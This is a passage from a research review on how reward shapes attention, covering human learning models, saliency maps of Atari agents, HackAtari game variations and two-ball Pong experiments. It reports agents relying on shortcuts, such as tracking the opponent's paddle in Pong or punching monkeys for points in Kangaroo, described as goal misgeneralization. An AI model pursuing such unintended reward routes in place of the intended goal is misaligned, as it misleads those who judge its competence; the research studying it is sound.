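*Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* (2018) estimates rodents' attention weights from their choices alone, and reports patterns quite different from those of Leong and colleagues. The two studies also differ in species and task, so the disagreement cannot show which method is better.

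### Which part of the record predicts attention

So far, attention has been an input to the learning model. Leong and colleagues also tried to predict it, with three kinds of model. Choice-history models give priority to features that the person has chosen often or recently, whether or not those choices earned a point. Reward-history models count only choices that earned a point. The value model uses feature weights that rise and fall with the prediction error and decay for unchosen features. In every model, the strongest feature in each dimension determines how much attention that dimension receives.

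The value model predicted gaze best, with a smaller error than the closest reward-history model for 17 of the 25 participants (p < 0.05). It had a similar advantage on the combined measure. On the brain measure alone, the two models did not differ significantly (p = 0.31), though the value model still predicted attention clearly better than recent choice history did.

The close result between the value and reward-history models matters for persistence because they make different predictions for when rewards stop. The reward-history models change only on rewarded trials, so they predict that attention would stay where it was indefinitely. The value model also learns from missing rewards, so it predicts that attention would move away. Another analysis by Leong and colleagues, which relies on neither kind of model, supports the value model's prediction by showing that attention in this task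 leaves an unrewarding dimension within a few trials. Participants switched their main focus of attention on about a third of trials, and were more likely to switch after going unrewarded. Each of the last four outcomes had a detectable influence, and the most recent had the largest.

Two older theories of animal learning propose other rules. Mackintosh suggested in 1975 that animals attend to the features that best predict what will happen. Pearce and Hall suggested in 1980 that animals attend to features whose consequences are still uncertain, since these are the ones worth learning about. The rules differ most clearly for a feature that has reliably led to reward for a long time, which would get a lot of attention under Mackintosh's rule and very little under Pearce and Hall's.

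They also differ in what they predict after the reward stops. Suppose red alone has reached a weight of 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. The size of the prediction error jumps from 0 to 1 on the first unrewarded trial, then falls to 0.70, 0.49, and eventually 0.04 on the tenth. The Pearce-Hall rule therefore predicts that attention to red will rise sharply just after the change and then decline. A researcher who measured only the first few trials could mistake this rise for a reward-history bias.

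Leong and colleagues' results fit Mackintosh's rule better, but their task did not test the alternative fairly, because the features with the most uncertain consequences were in the irrelevant dimensions, which participants were trying to ignore. Both rules may be partly right. Leong and colleagues mention a proposal by Dayan and colleagues that people attend to predictive features when choosing and to uncertain ones when learning from the result. Gaze before the choice and gaze during the outcome were imperfectly correlated (r = 0.56), and a model that treated them separately predicted choices slightly better. The outcome appeared for only half a second, which left little time to measure attention during learning.

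The task also doesn't separate prediction from value, since the target both brings the most reward and predicts reward best. The colour search separates them better, because its high-paying and low-paying colours predicted their usual payments equally well. Mackintosh's rule alone would give those colours equal attention, so value must have played some role in the modest extra slowing from the high-paying colour.

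People and animals also repeat choices for reasons unrelated to value. Balcarras and colleagues (2016), in *Attentional Selection Can Be Predicted by Reinforcement Learning of Task-relevant Stimulus Features Weighted by Value-independent Stickiness*, studied macaques that had to learn which feature to attend to. Learned values explained most of the monkeys' selections, but not the errors that remained after they had mastered the task. The model could explain those errors only with stickiness, a tendency to repeat the previous selection regardless of its value.

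Stickiness is a form of selection history, and Leong and colleagues' comparison does not rule it out. They tested choice history as a rival to value and not as an addition to it. For an agent whose reward has moved from red to blue, the forecasts are as follows:

| What governs attention | Forecast for red after it stops paying |
|---|---|
| Choice history | Stays high for as long as the agent keeps choosing red |
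| Reward history | Stays high until choices of other features earn reward |
| Learned value | Falls with each unrewarded choice |
| Mackintosh's rule | Falls as blue becomes the better predictor |
| Pearce-Hall rule | Rises briefly, then falls |
| Value plus stickiness | Falls, but with extra repeats of red along the way |

A single measurement after the change could not distinguish these possibilities. The shape of the decline over successive trials would be much more informative.

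A learner may test one idea at a time, such as "red is rewarded", and drop it completely after enough failures, rather than adjust weights gradually. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* (2020) found evidence for both strategies. People relied more on testing hypotheses when the instructions said that few dimensions mattered, and more on feature values when many did. Averaging over many people can hide hypothesis testing, because sudden drops at different times combine into a smooth decline.

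The design of *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* (2022) could help separate selection history from reward history. Participants could specify some features of an object and let the computer choose the rest at random. Rewards therefore followed both features the participant had chosen and features the computer had chosen, and the model has a separate learning rate for each kind.

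### When a feature predicts several outcomes

All the models so far predict only the reward. Many other models of attention predict several outcomes at once but keep a single attention weight for each feature. *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail* (Dome, 2026) shows that this combination can fail.

These models adjust each feature's attention weight to reduce their total prediction error. Weights can't be negative, so an update that would take one below zero sets it to zero instead. This is sensible when there is only one outcome, because it removes features that predict nothing. When there are several outcomes, the model adds up the adjustments for all of them before changing the weight.

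Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that red has an attention weight of 0.4. Red is an excellent predictor of reward but does not predict three other outcomes, such as which sound will play next. Reward raises red's weight by 0.2, and each of the other outcomes lowers it by 0.2. The total change is −0.4, so the weight falls to zero and the model stops attending to its best predictor of reward. If instead one outcome raised the weight and another lowered it by the same amount, the weight would never change, however useful red was.

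Dome tested this in three simulations, each with three objects made from four features. Even in the easiest, where each object led to exactly one of three outcomes, the shared attention weights of all four features fell to zero. This happened across the whole range of step sizes Dome tried.

The proposed remedy gives each feature a separate attention weight for each outcome and adjusts each weight using only the error for that outcome. In the easiest simulation, 8 of the 12 separate weights stayed above zero. In the hardest, the model could store conflicting demands on a feature in separate weights. With a single outcome, the new model is the same as the old one.

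Dome used no human data, so the simulations do not show that people's attention works this way. They do show that a model can wrongly predict no reward-history bias merely because of how it adds up its errors. Separate weights also allow the bias to depend on what the agent is predicting, so it might attend to red when predicting reward but ignore it when predicting something else. If red stopped predicting reward but still predicted where an obstacle would appear, continued attention to red would be useful, not a bias. A tester would need to check what else red predicts before concluding that the agent is biased.

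### A neural-network version

Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, used the attention mechanism of transformers to put Leong and colleagues' equations into neural networks that play Atari games. In their simpler version, the network multiplies each feature's estimated value by that feature's attention weight and adds up the results, as in the human model. They then showed that ordinary transformer attention is a more general form of this calculation, in which features can also combine with one another.

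The networks received a list of features, such as the ball's horizontal position, rather than pixels. The list covered the current moment and three earlier ones. Pong had 8 features, Demon Attack 10 and Asteroids 41. Bramlage and Cortese trained each version ten times per game.

The simpler version improved slightly at Pong and failed at the other two games. The general version did well at all three. This may be because its attention maps often combined a feature with its own earlier values, which would reveal an object's speed and direction. A sum of separate feature values also cannot represent how the effect of a ball's position depends on where the paddle is. People in the human task did not have this problem, because only one feature mattered and its effect did not depend on the others.

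The version with easily interpreted attention weights therefore plays badly. The general version is harder to interpret because each feature's effect depends on many others and passes through further layers.

Bramlage and Cortese also tested whether an agent trained on reward could pick out the relevant features among many similar ones. They added features from one or three other copies of the same game, played by a separate trained agent. These distractors behaved like the real features but were unrelated to the agent's score. The general version performed best overall, although a deep convolutional network came close in the harder games. The general version's attention maps distinguished the real features from the copies.

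Appearance can't explain that preference, so the preference is good evidence that training shaped the priority. But reward may not be the cause, because the real features predicted the score and were also the only ones that responded to the agent's actions. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the agent control both copies and rewarding it for only one.

In a further experiment, one network could assign attention only by a feature's place in the list, and another only by its current content. The place-based network scored close to the full version, and the content-based network did much worse. After training, the place-based attention map stayed the same whatever happened in the game. Bramlage and Cortese never moved the reward to a different copy of the game, so they did not measure how much more training it would take to change the map.

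### Persistence or fading

Whether these models explain lasting bias depends on what happens to features the learner does not choose. In the usual capture test, people never select the formerly rewarded colour as their answer. With the younger adults' median decay rate of 0.42, an unchosen feature keeps 58% of its weight from one trial to the next, less than 7% after five trials and less than 0.5% after ten. But capture in the colour search lasted for hundreds of trials and returned in full when people came back days or weeks later. If decay means forgetting and the same weights cause capture, the model predicts that capture would fade much sooner than it did.

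The attention-weighted model makes the opposite error. It has no decay and updates only the features of the chosen object, so an old colour that nobody chooses keeps its weight forever. But Milner and colleagues found that capture does fade under some conditions. Both models predict choices well in games of 25 or 30 trials, but they make opposite predictions for a test in which the old colour is only a distractor.

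One way to reconcile them is to treat a glance at the distractor as a weak choice. In the attention-weighted model, attention scales both a feature's contribution to the expected reward and the change in its weight after the outcome. If shape and texture contribute nothing and η is 0.3, each unrewarded experience removes about 19% of red's weight when attention to colour is 0.8, but only 0.3% when it is 0.1. A person who mostly ignores colour would therefore unlearn the old value slowly. At attention of 0.1, red would still have 30% of its weight after 400 unrewarded exposures.

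That is roughly the timescale of fading in people, but the agreement is weak evidence because less than 1% would remain if attention were 0.2 instead of 0.1. Since the model can fit almost any speed of fading, checking it requires an independent measure of attention during the test, and Leong and colleagues' experiment had no phase without reward.

*Sensitivity to value-driven attention is predicted by how we learn from value* (Jahfari and Theeuwes, 2017) links learning models to attentional capture more directly. Participants first learned by trial and error which colours earned rewards, then took a capture test. A learning model fitted to the first phase estimated each person's learning rates, or how strongly they updated, after high and low rewards. People with higher learning rates after high rewards were later more distracted by the high-reward colours.

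This result shows that a model of someone's choices can predict something about their involuntary attention, but it does not explain why that attention lasts. Under the simple learning rule, a high learning rate makes a feature's weight rise faster with reward but also fall faster without it. The result may instead reflect a general sensitivity to large rewards that affects both the learning rate and attentional capture.

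Most artificial agents' networks have no built-in decay process that shrinks a feature's weight when the agent chooses something else. An agent that stops choosing red may therefore keep its old valuation of red, although further training could change it as a side effect. Forecasts that use the human decay rate would greatly overestimate how much such an agent forgets.

Researchers could also use the many-featured task to test for a lasting bias, because each game leaves behind an old target that no longer matters. Radulescu and colleagues set every weight back to zero at the start of each game, which assumes that no bias carries over. Researchers could instead carry over a fraction of the old weights and check whether the model better predicts gaze and choice in the first few trials of each game. The games that people failed to learn would be a useful comparison, since they often contain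 a feature that the person chose repeatedly for little reward. If the old targets attracted more attention than those features did, selection history alone would not explain the difference.

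## Atari agents: saliency maps checked by altering the game

Models of human choice have a separate weight for each feature, which researchers can track from trial to trial. A network that plays a video game from raw pixels has no such weights, so researchers have to alter its input and infer from the changes in its output which parts of the picture matter. Much of this work uses Atari 2600 games, which agents can learn from the screen and score alone and people can describe in terms of a few objects.

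### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make saliency maps by blurring parts of the screen. Maps of pixel sensitivity, the main alternative at the time, measure the effect of tiny changes that may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. Covering a patch with a grey square adds new edges to the picture, whereas a blur removes detail without adding much. If the patch contains the ball, for example, the blur makes the ball's position less certain.

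The method first makes a blurred copy of the whole frame. It then makes a mask, which has a value near 1 at the chosen point and falls smoothly towards 0 further away. The mask determines how much of the blurred copy to mix in at each pixel:

altered frame = original × (1 − mask) + blurred copy × mask

The network processes both the original and the altered frame. For each possible action it produces a number called a logit, and it converts the logits into action probabilities. The saliency of the chosen point is:

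saliency = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of (original logit − altered logit)²

Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Their networks also estimate the value of the current situation, and a second map shows how much each blur changes that estimate.

Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.6 and 0. The differences are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, so the saliency is ½ × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5, and the agent's preferred action switches from up to down. If blurring another patch raises all three logits by 1, its saliency is 1.5, three times as high, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A patch can therefore be bright on the map without affecting what the agent does.

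In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game's own program controls the opponent. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat this opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After examining saliency maps, they concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this particular, fully predictable opponent. From watching it play, they had first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But the maps showed almost nothing salient except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and almost nothing except the ball after the winning shot.

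That is plausible, but the maps cannot confirm it. The network has a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. If the network had already computed the ball's path, blurring the ball would change little, even if every move depended on the ball. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have tested the idea, but Greydanus and colleagues did not try this.

They did check the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's most likely move, and trained networks to predict the expert's moves. Control networks had random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of network played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly showed that only the first kind relied on the extra pixels. A perturbation map can therefore expose a shortcut that has its own place on the screen, provided the network has no other reason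 to respond to that place. When 31 students compared two such agents playing Breakout, seeing the maps raised the share who correctly judged the control agent's strategy to be more robust from 35.5% to 58.1%.

### Turning maps into predictions

Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about saliency maps from 11 papers. Most went beyond identifying where the network was sensitive. All of them treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Some explanations were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Only three claims had further evidence, and for one of them this was just more maps from other runs of the game.

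Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain situation, which leads to a certain behaviour. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the game changes. They changed the games using Toybox, a reimplementation of some Atari games that lets experimenters set the game's state directly. The game then draws the altered screen itself. Blurring a patch of the screen, by contrast, creates an image that never occurs in normal play and may affect the network unpredictably.

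Their first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then scores quickly by bouncing around above it. The tunnel can be bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall sideways, since a tunnel should then be salient wherever it is. The tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. Saliency therefore depended heavily on location. The test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at the moved tunnels.

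The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character, and the agent may have been using it to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score fixed, counted it down from 3,000, repeatedly reset it to zero, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, and the drop was clearest with the resets and random numbers. The saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the tests, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

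This claim was partly right, since the agent's play did depend on the displayed score. This is odd because the score records past reward but has no effect on future reward. The saliency map correctly highlighted the score as important but did not show which changes to it would harm the agent's play.

The third claim was that nearby enemies were more salient, which would help the agent avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, saliency was not significantly related to distance for three of the five enemies, and was weakly related for the other two, in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away did not significantly change the saliency of any of them. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

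Researchers still have no ground truth against which to check saliency maps. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanation methods on the Atari console, whose workings are fully known. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, although success would not guarantee that it works on a trained network.

### Comparison with human gaze

A saliency map might seem more trustworthy if it matched where skilled people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for six games, not including Pong. They trained a network on expert players' recorded gaze to predict where an expert would look on any given screen, then compared its predictions with perturbation maps of agents at different stages of training.

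The correlation between human gaze and the agents' saliency maps was 0.17 before training, because even an untrained network responds more to visually prominent things. It rose to 0.32 after training, which means that human gaze accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the trained agents' maps. Agents' scores also correlated with their maps' similarity to human gaze, at 0.81 on average. But scores and similarity both tend to increase during training, so this does not show that attending to the right places improved play.

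Another of their experiments comes closer to testing how reward shapes attention. An agent's discount factor, γ, determines how much it values later rewards, with a reward *n* steps away worth γⁿ times an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 0.5% of its full value, and with γ at 0.9999 it is worth 99.5%. In Breakout, agents trained with γ at 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, while those trained with γ at 0.9999 responded to the display of remaining lives. The game and its rewards were the same, so the difference in γ must have changed what the agents prioritised. Because the rewards never stopped, the experiment doesn't show whether these priorities would have outlasted them.

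Human-like attention did not guarantee good decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' saliency maps were closer to human gaze just before the agents lost a life than at other times. *CR-Eyes* (2026) compared human gaze with that of an agent that has to choose where to look, and still found systematic differences, including that people looked mostly at the centre of the screen, unlike the agent.

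### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest example of a sensible-looking map that misled researchers comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a person would consider relevant. They discovered the problem through a different kind of agent, which receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. This agent calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, then chooses an action with a decision tree that people can read. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

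This works because the game programs the opponent to follow the ball up and down with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate above 0.99, so an agent that stays level with the opponent is nearly always level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more dependable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks used the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible but leaving it playing. Scores for both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Agents that had never received the opponent's position learned to play both versions, so the ball provides enough information. But the networks had not been trained on screens without an opponent, and the change itself might have disrupted their play.

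A second variation keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball is travelling towards the agent. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain that they did not have the game's source code, so they built the variation by changing values in the console's memory while the game was running. At each step, their software compares the ball's position with its previous position and, if the ball is moving towards the agent, puts the opponent's paddle back at the height where it last hit the ball. The opponent moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball. While the agent is preparing to return the ball, the opponent's paddle is therefore no longer a guide to the ball's position, but the ball itself is as informative as before. The variation is a feature-conflict test because following the ball and following the paddle now lead to different moves.

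In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents trained with six learning algorithms. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions. The last column shows the change after subtracting that baseline.

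| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. A score of −15 means the agent won about 6 points to the opponent's 21, so these agents could return some balls without relying on the opponent. IMPALA's small drop was within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training procedure makes it more robust, but they did not test this. The human players were beginners who lost most points in both versions, and their improvement was also within the margin of error.

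The shortcut also depended on how the agent received the picture. Two versions of PPO that saw the objects with the background removed scored 18 and 19 in ordinary Pong, and both still scored 12 when the opponent froze. Their training was shorter than that of the ordinary PPO agents, but the game, algorithm and rewards were the same, so reward alone did not determine how heavily an agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

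### Making the games easier

HackAtari grew from 50 variations on 16 games to more than 224 variations on 33 games by the 2025 study. Blüml and colleagues used it to look for shortcuts more widely. Many earlier tests had made the games harder, and an agent that fails a harder game may lack the skill needed to play it. The researchers therefore concentrated on changes that should leave a person's score the same or better, and recruited people to check this.

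According to their appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, although the main text also gives a figure of 134. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. Average scores rose on the variation in 13 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The instructions for Freeway also described the change to players, and the agents had no access to that information.

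The agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more. These agents are fairly small networks that each learned a single game, so the results do not carry over directly to today's large general-purpose models.

The results for Freeway are especially odd. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the variation all the cars stand still. People averaged 18 crossings in the original game and 36 in the variation. IMPALA improved slightly, from 33 to 35, but PPO fell from 31 to 8, and the other four algorithms made almost no crossings in the variation.

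In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO scored 7,225 in the original maze but only 357 in a different one, a fall of 98% after subtracting the scores of random play. People's scores also fell, by 37% on the same measure, so some of PPO's drop may be due to the new maze being harder.

### What a drop in score proves

A drop in score shows that the change removed something the agent needed, but not whether that was a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose about fivefold. Delfosse and colleagues report in the first HackAtari paper that fighting monkeys in the original game earns 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys therefore has nothing to earn points from once they are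 removed.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents in the version without monkeys, and those scored 0 as well. Because PPO could not learn the altered game even from scratch, the original agents' failure is not good evidence of a shortcut.

The same check shows that the altered version of Pong is learnable. In that study, the scores of PPO agents trained on the ordinary game fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but agents trained with the freezing opponent reached 18.1. Agents can therefore play well from the ball alone, so reliance on the opponent's paddle is the best explanation for the drop.

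This reliance differs from a reward-history bias. Following the paddle was an efficient way to find the ball as long as the two moved together. In the altered game, the agent still earns points by getting the ball past the opponent, and only the paddle's reliability has changed. The agents' weights were also frozen during the test, so they could not learn about the change. Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as goal misgeneralization, though an agent with the right goal could also follow the paddle because it relies on the wrong evidence.

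Reward history also doesn't explain why the agents preferred the paddle to the ball, because the two moved together throughout training and preceded the same rewards. The ball flickered, so a simpler explanation may be that the paddle was easier to see.

To test for a lasting bias, researchers could keep training these agents against the freezing opponent and record how long they go on following its paddle. They could compare them with agents that had learned to play equally well while the opponent's paddle moved independently of the ball. Agents trained from scratch would be a worse control because they also have to learn the rest of the game. To link the bias specifically to reward, researchers would also have to vary how much reward had followed use of the paddle.

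Software for such experiments is improving. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting the console's memory, and it gives them every object's position. Researchers are also starting to test new agents on HackAtari's variations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests agents trained on 13 games this way, with five separately trained agents for each method and game. Measurement has also become more precise, because Beylier and colleagues turn saliency maps into attention profiles for individual objects, which researchers can track during training.

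## Pong with two balls, one rewarded and one not

Altering an Atari game can show what a trained agent relies on, but the agents in those tests had all earned points under the same rules. To find out how reward affects attention, researchers need agents that see nearly the same scene but are rewarded for different things in it. Beylier and colleagues added an extra ball to Pong that earned points in one version of the game and nothing in another. They measured how much attention the agents gave each ball during training, then tested which ball the agents would go for.

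### From saliency maps to attention profiles

A saliency map gives a value for every pixel, which makes it hard to compare agents or follow one agent over time. Beylier and colleagues add up the values within each object to get an attention profile, which lists each object's share of the total. A series of profiles taken during training is an attention trajectory.

They make the maps mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and works back towards the pixels, dividing each neuron's relevance among the inputs that activated it:

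relevance passed to an input = relevance of the neuron × (that input's contribution ÷ all inputs' contributions)

An input's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In every layer except the one nearest the pixels, the Pong version of the method counts only positive contributions, so it can understate the importance of an object that mainly suppresses neurons.

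Beylier and colleagues apply the method twice. They first trace the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the neurons that together hold 90% of the relevance. They then trace each of those neurons back to the pixels, starting each one at a relevance of 1. For a single image, the calculation is:

attention to an object = the sum, over the kept neurons, of (relevance of the neuron × share of its pixel relevance that lies on the object)

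Suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3, and half of the first neuron's pixel relevance and a fifth of the second's fall on the ball. The ball's attention is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. The profile averages such values over 50 images.

Those 50 images stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights. If each profile used scenes from the agent's latest games, it could change merely because a better player reaches different scenes. The images come from games played by both trained and untrained agents, and each shows every object without overlap. When Beylier and colleagues used fresh images for Breakout instead, the overall pattern was the same, though some changes differed in size.

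An object's appearance can still affect its share. In Pong, doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share before any training. Comparing two balls of the same size is therefore safer than comparing a ball with a paddle.

### Three versions of Pong

In every version, the agent gains a point when the main ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the main ball itself. The versions differ in the extra ball:

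| Version | How the extra ball moves | Reward for the extra ball |
|---|---|---|
| One-ball | No extra ball | None |
| Unpaid-ball | Bounces off the walls and both paddles | None |
| Paid-ball | Bounces off the walls and the agent's paddle, but passes through the opponent's | +1 when the agent hits it, −1 when the agent misses it |

Both balls start in the middle and head for the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version with A2C, an algorithm that learns from recent play and then discards that data. They followed ten agents per version throughout training.

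Attention developed in the same order in all three versions. It began on the displayed scores, then moved to the ball or balls, the opponent's paddle, and finally the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with a rise in the agents' scores. The networks barely distinguished the two balls at first, but distinguished them more as training continued.

By the end of training, agents attended more to the main ball when the extra ball was unrewarded, and more to the extra ball when it was rewarded. The published charts show these shares of attention without exact figures. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the preference for the rewarded extra ball as slight. That preference is sensible, because hitting the extra ball earns a point immediately,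 whereas hitting the main ball earns one only if the opponent then misses.

To test how consistently the two-ball versions differed, Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of profiles from the 100 agents and ranked the distances. Their statistic, R, is 1 if every pair of agents from different versions is further apart than every pair from the same version, and about 0 if the version makes no difference. R was 0.97, with a p-value of 0.01, the lowest their test could produce because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones. R measures how reliably the groups differ, but not by how much.

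Reward may not be the only cause of the difference. The extra ball passes through the opponent's paddle only in the rewarded-ball version, so its movement differs too. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between simulated driving agents that differed only in their reward function. One was penalised whenever a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away, and it kept more attention on other road users even when there was no threat. But the study measured attention weights, which may not match influence on behaviour.

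### Which ball the agents pursued

Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment. The balls were further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one. Agents most often hit the ball they had given more attention. Those trained in the version where the extra ball earned no reward still sometimes hit it.

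This agreement between attention and choice supports the profiles as a guide to behaviour. It doesn't show that attending to a ball causes an agent to pursue it, because the reward rules could have produced both the attention and the pursuit. Comparing agents trained on the same version would test this better, since their reward rules would be the same.

Ball colour did not explain the preferences. Beylier and colleagues trained 20 new agents per version with the ball colours swapped. Attention still favoured the main ball when the extra ball earned no reward, and the extra ball when it earned a reward. However, the software converts each frame to greyscale before the network receives it. By the standard formula, the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow one 226, so the agents had little colour difference to use.

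The preferences also appeared with three other saliency methods, including the blurring method from the Atari studies, but layer-wise relevance propagation showed them most clearly. The other methods placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background. They also assigned more saliency to the agent's displayed score, perhaps because saliency from the nearby paddle spread onto it.

### The bricks in Breakout

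In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues ran a stronger check on the profiles by altering the object that received the attention. Atrey and colleagues had found this kind of check to be rare.

The experiment compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. A2C and PPO learn only from recent play, while DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly from a store of past experience called a replay buffer. Early in training, before their results noticeably improved, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and their own paddle. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted attention back to the bricks, ending with about 60% of their attention there, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

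The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training when the bricks were recoloured, but the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This weakness would not have been apparent from the agents' ordinary scores, since QR-DQN reached about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did, while DQN reached about 200.

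All these agents played the same game for the same rewards, so the reward rule alone did not determine how much attention the bricks received. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the replay buffer, which lets a network learn many times from a rare event. They varied its capacity from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps, training three agents at each setting. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

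A replay buffer complicates the idea of a reward history, because a log of the agent's games records each reward once, but the agent may have learned from it many times.

### Attention to a ball that never paid

Agents that had never been rewarded for hitting the extra ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it. Someone who examined only these trained agents, without knowing their history, could easily have mistaken this attention for an effect of past reward.

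Several other explanations are more likely. The two balls look almost identical in greyscale, and in this version both bounce off the walls and paddles, so an agent may have to process both to tell which one is rewarded. The game keeps the opponent's paddle level with the main ball, so the agent could identify that ball by comparing each ball's height with the paddle's. The 2024 study found many neurons that responded to a combination of balls and the opponent's paddle, which fits this idea but does not establish it.

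Training also gives the agent limited reason to ignore the extra ball. Hitting it doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless the agent misses the main ball as a result. Rewards for hitting the main ball may also raise the value the agent assigns to hitting anything that looks like a ball. In that case, the agent would value hitting the extra ball because it shares a previously rewarded feature with the main ball, even though hitting the extra ball was never rewarded.

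Visual prominence may also contribute. Guo and colleagues found that it affects even untrained networks, so we should expect some attention to a small, bright, moving object regardless of its reward.

### The missing condition

None of the three Pong versions includes a previously rewarded ball. An experimenter could create one by training agents with a rewarded extra ball, then removing that reward and continuing training. A control group would train for just as long with an extra ball that was never rewarded. After the reward is removed, both groups would play under the same rules, so a consistent difference between them would have to come from their earlier training.

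Agents that get no reward for hitting the extra ball will hit it far less often, so a third group that gets a smaller reward for each hit would help separate the effect of reward from that of practice.

| Group | Reward per hit on the extra ball, first phase | Second phase | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly paid | 1 | 0 | Any lasting effect of a large reward |
| Slightly paid | 0.2 | 0 | The effect of similar practice with less reward |
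| Never paid | 0 | 0 | The attention an extra ball attracts anyway |

The experimenter would repeat the attention profile and the 100-trial test at intervals after the change. The bias each time would be the formerly rewarded group's figure minus the never-rewarded group's. In the 100-trial test, the bias would also lower the agent's score, since an agent that goes for the extra ball misses the main one and loses a point.

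The existing game would need some changes. The extra ball should move in the same way for every group and in both phases. Missing it should carry no penalty, because otherwise the agents would have a history of avoiding losses as well as earning rewards, and the two may affect attention differently. In people, *Value-based attention capture* found no evidence that a colour associated with losses drew attention later.

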